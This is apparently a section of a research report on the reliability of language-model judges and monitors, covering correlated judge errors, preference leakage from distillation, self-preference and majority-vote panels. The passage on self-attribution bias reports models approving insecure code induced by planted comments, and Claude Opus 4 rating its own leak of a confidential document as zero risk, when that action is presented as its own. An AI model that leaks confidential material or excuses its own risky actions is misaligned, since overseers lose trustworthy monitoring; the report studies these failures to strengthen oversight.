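Goel and colleagues warn that as models improve, people will rely more on AI oversight just as the models' mistakes become more alike. They measured this overlap in mistakes between models of similar ability, so the trend applies most directly when one frontier model checks another. A small judge avoids much of the overlap. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, the errors of frontier and small judges had an average correlation of only 0.07 on RewardBench 2.

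Whether that makes the small judge a better checker depends on how much less accurate it is. The paper's averages and the formula for joint failures give a rough estimate for a case where a frontier judge decides 1,000 pairs and a second judge flags every decision it disagrees with. In the table, frontier judges were 71% accurate and small judges 65% on PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of response pairs with safety labels. The averages for the separate and combined groups imply a correlation of about 0.16 between frontier and small judges on that set.

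| Test | Second judge | Wrong decisions flagged | Right decisions flagged | Share of flags that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | Small | 44 of 80 | 304 of 920 | 13% |
| RewardBench 2 | Frontier | 32 of 80 | 32 of 920 | 50% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Small | 154 of 290 | 214 of 710 | 42% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Frontier | 82 of 290 | 82 of 710 | 50% |

On RewardBench 2, the small judge catches more of the wrong decisions than a second frontier judge, but these are hard to find among its many false alarms. On the safety pairs, where the two kinds of judge are almost equally accurate, the small judge catches nearly twice as many wrong decisions as the second frontier judge, and its flags are only slightly less reliable. A small judge therefore looks most useful on tasks that frontier models also find hard.

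The safety result may make the small judge look more accurate than it is, however. If some labels are wrong, frontier judges that agree with each other against a label may be right, and a small judge that sides with the label is then wrongly credited with catching an error. To check this, people would have to re-examine the pairs where the frontier judges agree with each other but not with the label.

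## Judges of models trained on the judge's own output

The models in the previous section resembled one another because their developers had used similar text and methods. The connection can be much more direct when one model is trained on another's output. A developer who wants to teach a new model, the student, to follow instructions needs thousands of example answers, and it is cheap to have a strong model write them. The developer then needs a judge to evaluate the student, and may well choose the model that wrote the example answers.

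Li and colleagues use the term *preference leakage* for a judge's inflated scoring of a student model trained on the judge's output. Three well-known tests of chat models, AlpacaEval 2.0, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench, used GPT-4 as the judge. The models they ranked included Vicuna and Alpaca, which were trained on the output of GPT models. Nobody can list all such cases, because most developers do not disclose their training data.

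### Two judges and their students

To measure the effect, Li and colleagues had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They trained one copy of Mistral-7B on each set of answers, and did the same with Qwen2.5-14B. They used versions of both small models without instruction training, because that training could already have included another model's answers. The trained copies, called students, then answered the 500 questions in Arena-Hard and the 805 in AlpacaEval 2.0, and the three large models judged which of two students had answered better.

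Let WR(i, j) be the win rate that judge j gives to the student of model i. The preference leakage score, which the introduction described in words, is then

PLS = ½ × [(WR(i, i) − Aᵢ)/Aᵢ + (WR(j, j) − Aⱼ)/Aⱼ]

where Aᵢ is the average of the two judges' win rates for the student of i, and Aⱼ the same for the student of j.

On AlpacaEval, GPT-4o preferred its own Mistral student over Gemini's in 55.1% of comparisons, while Gemini preferred its own student in 63.2% and GPT-4o's in 36.8%. Each judge gave its own student a win rate 9.15 points above that student's average across the two judges. This is 19.9% of the average for GPT-4o's student and 16.9% for Gemini's, and the score is the mean of the two, 18.4%. When two students are about equally good, the score roughly equals the gap between the two judges' win rates for the same student, which is 18.3 points here.

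The table gives the average score on the two tests, in percent, including later runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Judges, each with its own student | Mistral-7B students | Qwen2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6 | 27.9 |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4 | 21.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3.5 | 11.8 | 14.8 |
| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 | 10.4 | 11.7 |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1 | 1.7 |
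| Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 | −3.5 | 0.9 |

Both judges read the same answers, so a student cannot raise the score just by being better. But the score measures only how far the judges differ. It would be zero if GPT-4o and Llama both gave GPT-4o's student a win rate of 60% when people would give it 50%. Values near zero may therefore mean that the two judges share a bias, not that either is fair. In a comparison with human verdicts on 100 questions, Gemini favoured its own students most and Llama least.

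### Closer and more distant relatives

The same-model score of 23.6% comes from two Mistral models, one trained on GPT-4o's output and the other on Gemini's. Li and colleagues used this pair to test more distant relationships between the judge and the model that generated the training data.

| Relationship | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6 |
| Inheritance, same prompts | 19.3 |
| Inheritance, new prompts | 22.3 |
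| Same family, same series | 8.9 |
| Same family, different series | 2.8 |

In the inheritance test, a Mistral model trained on the judge's answers wrote a new set of answers, and a fresh Mistral model learned from those. Most of the effect remained. The difference between 19.3% and 22.3% probably means little, since rewording the judges' instructions raised the same-model score on Arena-Hard from 28.7% to 38.7%.

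To test the effect of model families, they kept the students and replaced the judges, first with GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, then with the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro. The score dropped to 2.8% with the older judges, but those judges are also weaker, and noisier verdicts may account for some of the drop. Judges that chose at random would give every student a 50% win rate and produce a score of zero.

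Real training sets usually mix several sources, so Li and colleagues kept 10, 30, 50 or 70% of the judge's 30,000 answers and replaced the rest with human-written answers or answers from various other models. The score rose with the share of the judge's answers, and they found no threshold below which the effect disappeared. If the relation were proportional, a 10% share would give a score of about 2%. A developer would hardly notice a score that small, but it could reverse the order of two closely matched models.

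Smaller students tended to have higher scores. Among the Qwen 2.5 models, the score was 35.4% at 3 billion parameters and 27.9% at 14 billion. Li and colleagues suspect that small models mostly learn features that recur in every example, such as layout. Two other results suggest that surface features matter. When a separate model rewrote the answers to neutralise their style, the score fell from 17.5% to 9.0% for GPT-4o and Gemini, but only from 18.8% to 14.6% for Llama and Gemini. The effect was also weakest on mathematics questions, which have a definite answer.

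The judges did not seem to recognise their own students' answers. When asked whether an answer came from their own student, they were right 30 to 53% of the time, no better than guessing. A small BERT classifier trained on the students' answers identified which of the three students had written an answer 82% of the time. The answers therefore contain detectable traces, as *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* also notes of distilled models in general. But instructing a judge to ignore its own students' work is unlikely to help, because the judge does not seem able to identify it.

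The evidence from public leaderboards is thin. Three Vicuna models ranked an average of 1.3 places higher on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 was the judge, than on LMArena, where people vote. Three models are too few to rule out other explanations.

### Learning from verdicts

A student can also learn from a judge's verdicts without copying its text. In another test by Li and colleagues, the student wrote two answers to each prompt, the judge picked the better one, and the student was trained to write more answers like the one picked. The preference leakage score was only 5.2%, so verdicts passed on much less of the judge's preferences than example answers did, though verdicts can still pass on a judge's mistakes.

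Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained two student models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, to answer short factual questions or reply "I don't know". A judge of similar size, without a reference answer, gave one point for an answer it accepted, nothing for one it rejected and half a point for "I don't know". With the default threshold, a Qwen3.5-9B judge accepted so many wrong answers that the students learned to answer everything. Yue and Vance therefore made the judges stricter. In the main case, they did this until the judges accepted only 35% of the untrained student's answers.

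Of the 750 training questions, 17 asked for the capital of a state that no longer exists. Llama answered 12 of these correctly, but the Qwen judge rejected 11 of the 12 answers. It rejected some of them despite rating them as probably correct. For example, it gave "Rome" a 96% probability of being right as the capital of the Roman Republic, but the strict threshold was above 98%.

After training, Llama refused to name 98% of the 187 former capitals it had named correctly before, although none of them had appeared in the training data. It still named nearly all present-day capitals. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it gave the right answer for 94% of the capitals it had refused to name.

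To check the cause, Yue and Vance copied the rejections of a milder judge that accepted as many answers as the answer key did, and changed only the verdicts on the twelve capitals. Llama refused 5% of the unseen former capitals when all twelve verdicts were "correct" and 90% when all were "incorrect". Wrong acceptances carried over to new questions far less than wrong rejections did. Judges rewarded their own students' wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did on training questions, but only 3 points more often on new ones.

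If the same judge then evaluates the student, it will miss much of this damage. Each refusal gets half a point, while a right answer that the judge rejects gets nothing, so for most former capitals the refusals look like an improvement. Overall accuracy and the overall refusal rate didn't show the loss either. The experiment covers only short answers from memory, and an attempt to find the same pattern in another task was inconclusive.

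### Small judges taught by a larger one

Developers make many small judges by fine-tuning small open models on a large model's verdicts and written reasons, as Keeman and Keeman did for conversations about mental health. These judges can then inherit the larger model's preferences.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested this by training copies of Mistral-7B on the same pairs of responses, each with a different teacher's verdicts and reasons. They then ran these judges on part of OffsetBias, a set of trick questions for judges. GPT-4 wrote every bad response in this part, after being told to go off topic, leave things out or include errors, and other models wrote the good ones. The table gives the judges' accuracy in percent, with two sets of human preferences for comparison.

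| Teacher of the Mistral-7B judge | MT-Bench | Arena-Human | OffsetBias |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1 | 46.2 | 32.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 69.5 | 56.5 | 26.9 |
| GPT-4 | 70.0 | 58.3 | 18.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.5 | 56.5 | 36.0 |
| GPT-4, with corrections | 71.5 | 59.8 | 39.1 |

The judge taught by GPT-4 agreed with people slightly more often than the one taught by GPT-3.5, but on OffsetBias it preferred the bad GPT-4 response 82% of the time. Testing only on general human preferences would not have revealed this. The judge taught by Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from another developer, agreed with people about as often and chose the good response on OffsetBias twice as often.

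Even the untrained judge preferred the bad responses 68% of the time, so something besides training must make them attractive. Because GPT-4 wrote all of them, the test can't fully distinguish a preference for GPT-4's prose from a preference for polished but useless answers. Bad responses from a second model would help separate the two. Still, the judges shared the same base model and training pairs, so the difference between them must come from their teachers.

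Liu and colleagues conclude that both the verdicts and the written reasons carry the bias. To isolate the reasons, they kept only training pairs on which GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 gave the same verdict. The gap between the two trained judges on OffsetBias then shrank from 8.7 to 5.0 points, but only because the judge trained on GPT-3.5's output got worse. With a different training set, the gap grew from 6.1 to 7.3 points. These results are good evidence that the reasons carry the bias, but only weak evidence that the verdicts do. In one example, GPT-4 praised depth and extensive citations in its reasons, and the small judge then rewarded such features in responses that missed the topic.

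The corrections in the last row use a second, cheaper model, here GPT-3.5, to help remove pairs with doubtful verdicts and to rewrite the reasons so they focus on serious flaws. The corrections more than doubled the judge's accuracy on OffsetBias but left it below chance.

Distillation can link a small judge to the model it evaluates even when different companies developed them, for example if both were trained on GPT-4's outputs.

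### When the judge's own answer is better

A judge might prefer its own answers, or those of a related model, because they are better. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) found that models with a stronger preference for their own text were also better at recognising it, and examined whether they preferred the text because they had written it. But a model that writes well and judges accurately will also often choose its own text, so Awuni and colleagues compared different judges on the same answers. In their data, the difference between a judge's support for its own model family and its support for others correlated at 0.95 with the quality of that family's answers.

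Human ratings offer another way to control for quality. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, had nine models answer 596 prompts and then rate all the answers, which three people also rated. They fitted the equation

judge's score = constant + β × human score + γ (if the answer is the judge's own) + λ (if it comes from another model in the judge's family)

with separate constants for each judge and each rating criterion. Here γ is the extra credit that a judge gives its own answer over another of equal human-rated quality. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured both their own answers and those of their families. Two older Claude models showed almost no preference for their own answers, and Llama 3 8B rated its own lower.

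This control depends on the quality of the human ratings, and the raters' chance-corrected agreement was low, at 0.28. If a judge notices real quality that the average human rating misses, its higher score will look like favouritism in the equation. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were among the strongest writers in the group, so part of their apparent bias could be accurate judgment. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) subtracts a "gold" judgment from the score a judge gives its own response, so its results likewise depend on the quality of that judgment.

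Ratings aren't needed when questions have checkable answers. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had eleven open models compare their own answers in mathematics, general knowledge and programming with those of seven other models. They looked at cases where exactly one of the two answers was right. When Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer to a mathematics problem, that answer was correct 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong, it still chose that answer 86% of the time in mathematics and 73% in general knowledge. Stronger models gave fewer wrong answers, but when their answer was wrong, they tended to choose it more often than weaker models did.

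*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* uses the baseline described in the previous section to measure how much of this is favouritism. On general-knowledge questions that Qwen2.5-72B had got wrong, the model gave its own answer a 62% probability of being the better one. Subtracting the probability it gave to other models' wrong answers left 19 percentage points. For Llama-3.1-8B, the same subtraction reduced 36% to almost zero. Across 37,448 comparisons, the baseline accounted for about 90% of the self-preference. The results were consistent when the other model had given the same wrong answer as the judge, so repeated mistakes do not explain the remaining 10%. The remainder was often largest for big models, so a small judge's main problem is probably that it cannot recognise a wrong answer, whichever model wrote it.

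Li and colleagues also compared GPT-4's verdicts with human ones on pairs involving models trained on GPT output. GPT-4 wrongly favoured one side 17.8 percentage points more often than the other. The paper describes the pairs in two ways, so it isn't clear whether GPT-4 was favouring its own answers or those of the models trained on GPT output. Warning GPT-4 against bias did not help, and having it reason before judging lowered the gap only to 15.6 points. Adjusting its scores with a separate set of labelled examples lowered the gap to 7.3 points.

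### The same output as the model's own action

A model may also rate the same output differently depending on where it appears in the conversation. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate program code and other actions in three arrangements. In the first, the user presented the action in a new conversation. In the second, the action appeared in one of the model's own earlier turns, and the user then asked the model to rate it. In the third, the model produced the action and rated it within a single turn.

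The models tended to rate the same action as more correct and less harmful when it was presented as their own. In one test, GPT-5 wrote fixes for real software problems and rated how likely each was to be correct, and automatic tests showed which ones worked. When GPT-5 rated the fixes in a new conversation, its ratings separated working from failing fixes with an AUC of 0.99. The AUC fell to 0.92 when the fix was in an earlier turn and to 0.89 when GPT-5 rated it in the same turn, mostly because GPT-5 gave failing fixes higher ratings. An AUC of 0.99 is surprisingly high for a model checking its own work, which suggests many of the failing fixes had obvious faults.

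The effect also appeared in safety decisions. Khullar and colleagues planted comments in program files that led models to write insecure code, then asked the models whether to approve it. In one setting, models were five times as likely to approve the code when it appeared as their own. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the leak of a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation, but 0 when the leak was its own earlier action. Shifts in the other direction were five to ten times rarer.

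Telling a model who had written the code made little difference to its ratings. In new conversations, they usually stayed within half a point on the ten-point scale whether the prompt named the model itself, another model or nobody. The bias came from where the code appeared in the conversation, and it was strongest when the model had actually written the code. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's fixes, its AUC was 0.99 even when the fixes appeared in Sonnet's own turns. A developer who tests a monitor on stored examples from other models can therefore miss the problem.

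More reasoning did not reliably help. Khullar and colleagues varied how much Claude Sonnet 4 could reason before rating the insecure code and found no consistent benefit, but Chen and colleagues found that long reasoning made judges less likely to choose their own wrong answers. The tasks may explain the difference, because a judge can find its mistake by working through a mathematics problem again but has no result to check when rating risk. The benefit is uncertain even on checkable questions, since *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* found that reasoning reduced self-preference in some models but seemed to increase it in Qwen models.

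A developer can remove self-attribution bias, but not shared error, by moving the output to a new conversation. Suppose a model has incorrectly learned that a library function returns a sorted list, and it writes a program that relies on this. In the same conversation, it may approve the program partly because it wrote it. In a new conversation, it no longer has that reason, but it may still approve the program because of the same error about the function. A second model that learned the same falsehood may approve the program too, even with no sign of who wrote it.

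A small monitor that checks another model's work should be less exposed to this bias, but it can still show it. In 200 computer-use scenarios, presenting actions to the rating models as their own lowered some risk ratings considerably, even though the models had not produced those actions. Developers should therefore give a monitor the other model's transcript as a document in the user's turn, rather than load it as the monitor's own conversation.

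## How much nine judges know together

A single judge may favour a model that resembles it or that learned from its output. A common remedy is to take a majority vote from a panel of judges from different developers, in the hope that when one makes a mistake, most of the others will be right.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

This hope has a mathematical basis in the jury theorem, which the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose that a group chooses between two options by majority vote, and that each member is right with the same probability p, independently of the others. If p is above one half, the majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties), and this probability approaches 1. If each member is right 70% of the time, a majority vote of three members is right 78% of the time, and a vote of nine is right 90% of the time.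 If p is below one half, larger groups do worse. At p = 40%, a majority vote of nine is right only 27% of the time.

Even judges that never see one another's votes may not be independent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), votes also correlate when they have common causes, such as shared evidence or concepts. For language models, these causes probably include the overlapping training text described in the introduction.

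The theorem's conclusion can fail if even a few items are misleading. Suppose nine judges are each right on 68% of items. If their errors are independent, the majority is right on 87%. Now suppose one item in five is a trap, which each judge gets right only 20% of the time, and each judge gets 80% of the ordinary items right. Each judge is still right on 68% of items overall, and the votes are still independent within each kind of item. But the majority now gets 98% of the ordinary items and 2% of the traps right, or 79% of all items. Adding more judges would raise this only to 80%, because a very large panel gets every ordinary item right and every trap wrong.

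The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the general dilemma behind this example. Votes become independent only once we sort the items by whatever misleads the voters. But then voters will be wrong more often than right on some kinds of item, which violates the theorem's other assumption.

### Three cheap judges instead of GPT-4

*Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known case for panels. It proposed replacing GPT-4, then the usual judge, with three cheaper models from different families: Command R (an open model with 35 billion parameters), Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 (both from their vendors' cheaper tiers).

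On three sets of factual questions, the judges had a reference answer, and the panel decided by majority vote whether a model's answer matched it. On hard prompts from Chatbot Arena, the panel averaged its members' scores, and the researchers compared the resulting ranking of models with the ranking from users' votes. The table gives Cohen's kappa with human labels for the question sets and the Pearson correlation between the rankings for Chatbot Arena.

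| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 | 0.817 |
| Command R | 0.734 | 0.902 | 0.815 | 0.817 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.749 | 0.894 | 0.873 | 0.883 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.726 | 0.859 | 0.833 | 0.883 |
| Panel of three | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 | 0.917 |

The panel agreed with people more closely than GPT-4 did on all four tests, at between a seventh and an eighth of the cost. GPT-4 did poorly partly because of its instructions. On Natural Questions, telling it not to overthink raised its kappa from 0.627 to 0.725, which was still below the panel's.

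The panel also treated the models it judged more evenly. On questions that require several searches, Verga and colleagues compared the accuracy each judge assigned to a model with the accuracy people assigned to it. The differences had a standard deviation of 2.2 points for the panel and 6.1 for GPT-3.5, the most uneven judge. On one of the two question sets, every model that also served as a judge got its most generous score from itself, and voting dilutes such favouritism.

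### Nine judges and two votes

Kohli measured how independent the judges in a larger panel are of one another. The nine judges were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Only GPT-4o-mini is a small model as this report uses the term.

In two of the three datasets, MNLI and SNLI, a judge reads a statement and decides whether a second statement follows from it, contradicts it or does neither. A monitor does something similar when it checks a claim against a passage. In the third, AlphaNLI, the judge picks the more plausible of two explanations for what happened between two events. A hundred people had labelled each item, and their most common label counted as correct. Kohli drew 1,000 items from each dataset, with equal shares of low, moderate and high human disagreement.

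The formula for effective votes comes from the variance of an average. If each judge's error has variance σ² and any two errors correlate at φ̄, the average of k errors has variance σ²(1 + (k−1)φ̄)/k. The average of n independent errors has variance σ²/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the formula from the introduction:

n_eff = k/(1 + (k−1)φ̄)

On MNLI, the average correlation was 0.391, so

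n_eff = 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9/4.128 = 2.18

As k grows with the average correlation φ̄ unchanged, n_eff rises toward a limit of 1/φ̄, which is 2.56 here. Five of the judges provide 1.96 effective votes on average, so the other four add only 0.22.

The number of effective votes measures how stable the average vote is, not how often the majority is right. To measure the loss in accuracy, Kohli recorded how often each judge gave each label, for each correct label and level of human disagreement, and then simulated nine judges voting independently at those rates. The table compares the accuracy of the simulated and real panels, in percent, and includes a test on RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two responses.

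| Dataset | Effective votes | Best single judge | Real panel | Independent panel | Shortfall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 71.8 | 72.0 | 94.0 | 22.0 |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 84.2 | 77.7 | 91.7 | 14.0 |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 91.2 | 88.7 | 96.3 | 7.6 |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 95.5 | 92.7 | 99.5 | 6.8 |

The loss comes from the judges tending to be right or wrong on the same items. On MNLI, all nine judges were right on 290 of the 1,000 items and all nine were wrong on 51. If their errors were independent and the items equally hard, we would expect all nine to be right on about 29 items and all nine to be wrong on none.

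On 29 of the 51 items, the nine judges also chose the same wrong label. Including these 29, the panel was unanimous on 319 items and right on 90.9% of them. If the judges were independent, a unanimous verdict would almost never be wrong. On the other 681 items, the majority was right 63.1% of the time. A cascade could therefore use unanimity to decide which cases to pass on, but about one in eleven of the unanimous verdicts it accepted would be wrong.

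Rewording the instructions, reversing the order of the labels or adding randomness did not help, and effective votes were between 2.15 and 2.18. When the judges reasoned before answering, the average correlation rose to 0.456 and the panel's accuracy fell to 69.2%.

Choosing judges from different developers helped little. Correlations averaged about 0.44 for pairs from the same developer and 0.39 for other pairs. The three most similar pairs each combined judges from different developers, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each of the seven families, effective votes fell to 1.93, because the best judges tended to fail on the same items. The least similar pair was Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Scout, at 0.16, so a team can find judges that differ, but knowing who developed them is little help in finding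 them.

### Disputed labels

Natural language inference questions often have no clear right answer. If 45 people choose one label and 40 choose another, nine judges that all choose the second all count as wrong, although their answer is reasonable. Such questions would raise the correlation between the judges' errors without any real shared failure.

Some of the evidence supports this objection. Of the 51 items that every judge got wrong, 36 were in the most disputed third of the data and only 5 in the least disputed third. On 22 of them, no label had the support of half the people. On average, 35% of people gave the same answer as the panel.

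But the correlation remains when the labels are clear. On the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed on the label, the panel had 2.67 effective votes, which corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.30 instead of 0.39. Disputed labels therefore seem to explain some of the correlation but not most of it, though 179 items with few errors give only a rough estimate.

Kohli also points to RewardBench, where each item has a fixed right answer and the panel had only 1.99 effective votes. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the judges are so accurate that a few wrong labels could explain much of the correlation, as on RewardBench 2.

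In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) ran 32 recent models, including GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6, on the same three datasets. They compared the spread of the panel's votes with the spread of the hundred human labels, which avoided choosing one correct label per item. On MNLI, the panel matched the human spread as closely as 2.3 people picked at random for each item would. The figure was 3.8 people on SNLI and 3.4 on AlphaNLI. With a single correct label per item, the 32 judges had between 1.97 and 2.23 effective votes, so newer models and a much larger panel had not raised the number.

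Comparing spreads is biased against panels that agree on the best answer. If people split 60, 30 and 10% between three labels, a panel that always chose the first would be worth only about two people, even though it made no mistakes. Li and colleagues also measured how varied the judges' departures from the human labels were, regardless of their size. By that measure, the panels were worth 4.2 to 6.5 people. The judges therefore differ more than an estimate of two effective votes implies, but much of that variety does not make their combined answer more accurate.

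### How independent people are

Kohli also calculated effective votes for people by drawing ten of the hundred labels for each item. Ten people had 5.8 effective votes on MNLI, 4.8 on SNLI and 4.0 on AlphaNLI, about twice as many as the nine models. Kohli takes this as a sign that the lack of independence is specific to language models.

But the comparison favours people, because their own most common label defines the right answer. On a question with two options, this means that most of the models can be marked wrong but most of the people cannot. If 80 of the 100 people shared a misconception, it would become the correct label, and a panel of models that all gave the true answer would be counted as sharing an error. A fairer test would use labels set independently by experts. The draws also mix labels from many people, so they cannot show how alike the votes of one fixed team would be.

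### The best judge and the average judge

Verga's panel beat a strong single judge, while Kohli's panel only matched its best member on MNLI and did worse than its best member on the other datasets. Kohli attributes the difference to which judge each panel was compared with. A panel easily beats its average member because voting removes mistakes that only one judge makes, but it can still lose to its best member when the others outvote that member's correct answers. Kohli's data fit this explanation, since the nine judges averaged 67.5% on MNLI and the panel scored 4.5 points higher.

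It only partly explains Verga's results, though. Their panel also beat its best member on three of the four tests, and lost only to Haiku on HotpotQA. But the margins on the question sets were only 0.014 and 0.004 in kappa, as we would expect from correlated errors. The three judges were also close in quality, so the panel had no outstanding judge to outvote. On SNLI, by contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone was 6.5 points more accurate than Kohli's panel.

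A panel can be useful even if it has few effective votes. *SynthAVE* (2026) describes a system that labels products for online shops with 21 judge configurations, some of which share a model family. It reports an average error correlation of 0.36 and about 2.6 effective votes, yet the panel outperformed every individual judge. The correlation was 0.53 within families and 0.34 between them, a larger difference than in Kohli's data.

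Such successes may be uncommon. *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (2026) examined groups drawn from 30 models, which answered hard multiple-choice questions instead of judging. Majority voting beat the strongest member in only 10% of groups of three. When the strongest member was chosen using separate questions, as it would have to be in practice, voting beat it in 19%. Yet in every group, the other members correctly answered some questions that the strongest one got wrong. In SLMJury's three-judge panels, voting also barely improved on Phi-4 alone.

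A panel can still be a sensible choice for a team that doesn't know which judge is best for its task. In Verga's tests, Haiku was the best panel member on two of the question sets and Command R on the third. A team with a few hundred labelled examples can use them to find the best judge, then run only that one instead of three or nine.

### Predicting a jury's accuracy

If correlation is what limits panels, a formula that includes it should predict their accuracy. Yang and colleagues tested this in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, using juries of repeated samples from a single model.

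Their formula gives each item its own probability q that a vote on it is right. Across items, q follows a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1, whose average is the judge's accuracy p. Its shape depends on the correlation ρ between votes on the same item:

q ~ Beta(ps, (1−p)s), with s = 1/ρ − 1

When ρ is near 0, q is close to p on every item, and Condorcet's theorem applies. When ρ is near 1, q is close to 0 or 1 on each item, so further votes repeat the first. The jury's accuracy is the probability that most of its K votes are right, averaged over the distribution of q.

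A majority of three votes is right with probability 3q² − 2q³. If a judge is right 70% of the time, three votes raise its accuracy to 78.4% when ρ is 0, but only to 70.4% when ρ is 0.7.

Real juries had correlations at least this high. On LLMBar, ρ was between 0.66 and 0.71 for the MiniMax judges and between 0.94 and 0.97 for the Qwen 3 judges. Qwen3-1.7B judged 46.3% of the pairs correctly with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five.

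Predictions that assumed independence were typically off by 7.8 points on LLMBar and 9.3 on PandaLM. Including the correlation reduced the typical error to 0.8 and 0.4 points, and no prediction was off by as much as two points. Yang and colleagues estimated ρ from the juries' own votes, so the good fit doesn't show that the formula can forecast the accuracy of an untested jury. Juries made up of different models also did worse than independence would predict.

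The same formula fits Kohli's nine different judges surprisingly well. From their average accuracy of 67.5% and average correlation of 0.391 on MNLI, it predicts that all nine will be right on 28.8% of items and all nine wrong on 4.7%. The actual figures were 29.0% and 5.1%. It predicts a majority accuracy of 70.9%, compared with an actual 72.0%, though MNLI has three labels, so the correct one can win with fewer than five votes. For an unlimited number of such judges, the formula predicts about 72%, only one point more than it predicts for nine.

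### Weighting the votes

A majority vote counts all judges equally, so better ways of combining the votes might recover some of the lost accuracy. Kohli tried three, including the Dawid–Skene method, which estimates each judge's error rates without labels. It alternates between guessing the right answers from the votes and estimating the error rates from those guesses. This lowered accuracy on MNLI from 72.0% to 70.7% but raised it on AlphaNLI from 88.7% to 89.5%, recovering about a tenth of the accuracy lost there. Weighting each judge by its accuracy on labelled items had almost no effect.

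The third method also used the correlations and gave less weight to judges whose errors overlapped with other judges' errors. It closed a fifth of the shortfall on RewardBench but reduced accuracy on AlphaNLI to 86.2%.

By Kohli's figures, giving all the weight to the best judge would close 46% of the shortfall on SNLI, 33% on AlphaNLI and 41% on RewardBench. That is also a weighting scheme, so Kohli's conclusion that no weighting scheme can get more out of about two effective votes is too strong. On MNLI, at least one judge was right on 229 of the 280 items the panel got wrong. The votes therefore contain more information than the majority uses, but without labels we lack a way to tell which judge to believe.

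### Methods that allow for dependence

The Dawid–Skene method assumes that judges err independently given the right answer, so it counts the same evidence twice when two judges are near copies. Suppose that "yes" and "no" are equally likely beforehand, that judges A and B are each right 80% of the time and always vote alike, and that judge C errs independently and is right 85% of the time. If A and B vote "yes" and C votes "no", a method that assumes independence multiplies the odds from A and B (4 × 4 = 16) and divides by C's odds (5.67), which gives 2.8 to 1 in favour of "yes", a probability of 74%. But B's vote adds nothing to A's, so the correct odds are 4/5.67, or 0.71 to 1, and the probability of "yes" is 41%.

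Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026) correct this in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*. The Ising model, which comes from physics, has one parameter for each judge and one for each pair of judges, measuring how strongly the two tend to vote alike. In the simpler version, the pair parameters are the same whatever the right answer is, and the result is a weighted vote with adjusted weights. In the fuller version, the pair parameters can depend on the right answer, so the level of agreement is also evidence about that answer. If judges tend to vote alike on toxic comments and split on harmless ones, a nearly unanimous vote suggests that a comment is toxic, even when the vote is for "harmless".

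They prove that in cases of this kind, the fuller method's error approaches zero as judges are added, while a method that assumes independence keeps making errors at a fixed rate. The proof assumes that shared errors affect the pattern of votes. If nine judges agree on a wrong answer exactly as they would on a right one, no method can use the votes to tell the two apart.

With six judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, the gains were considerable. The methods learned only from the judges' votes, and the table shows their accuracy in percent.

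| Task | Majority vote | Weighted vote, independence assumed | Pairs, simpler version | Pairs, fuller version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the passage answer the question? | 80 | 82 | 88 | 90 |
| Is the comment toxic? | 69 | 72 | 77 | 79 |
| Is the summary correct? | 60 | 61 | 64 | 68 |

These gains are larger than any that Kohli found, but the tasks and judges differ, and the table leaves out the best single judge. The fuller version has many parameters to estimate, so it needs votes on many items. Here it had 1,000 to 3,000 per task.

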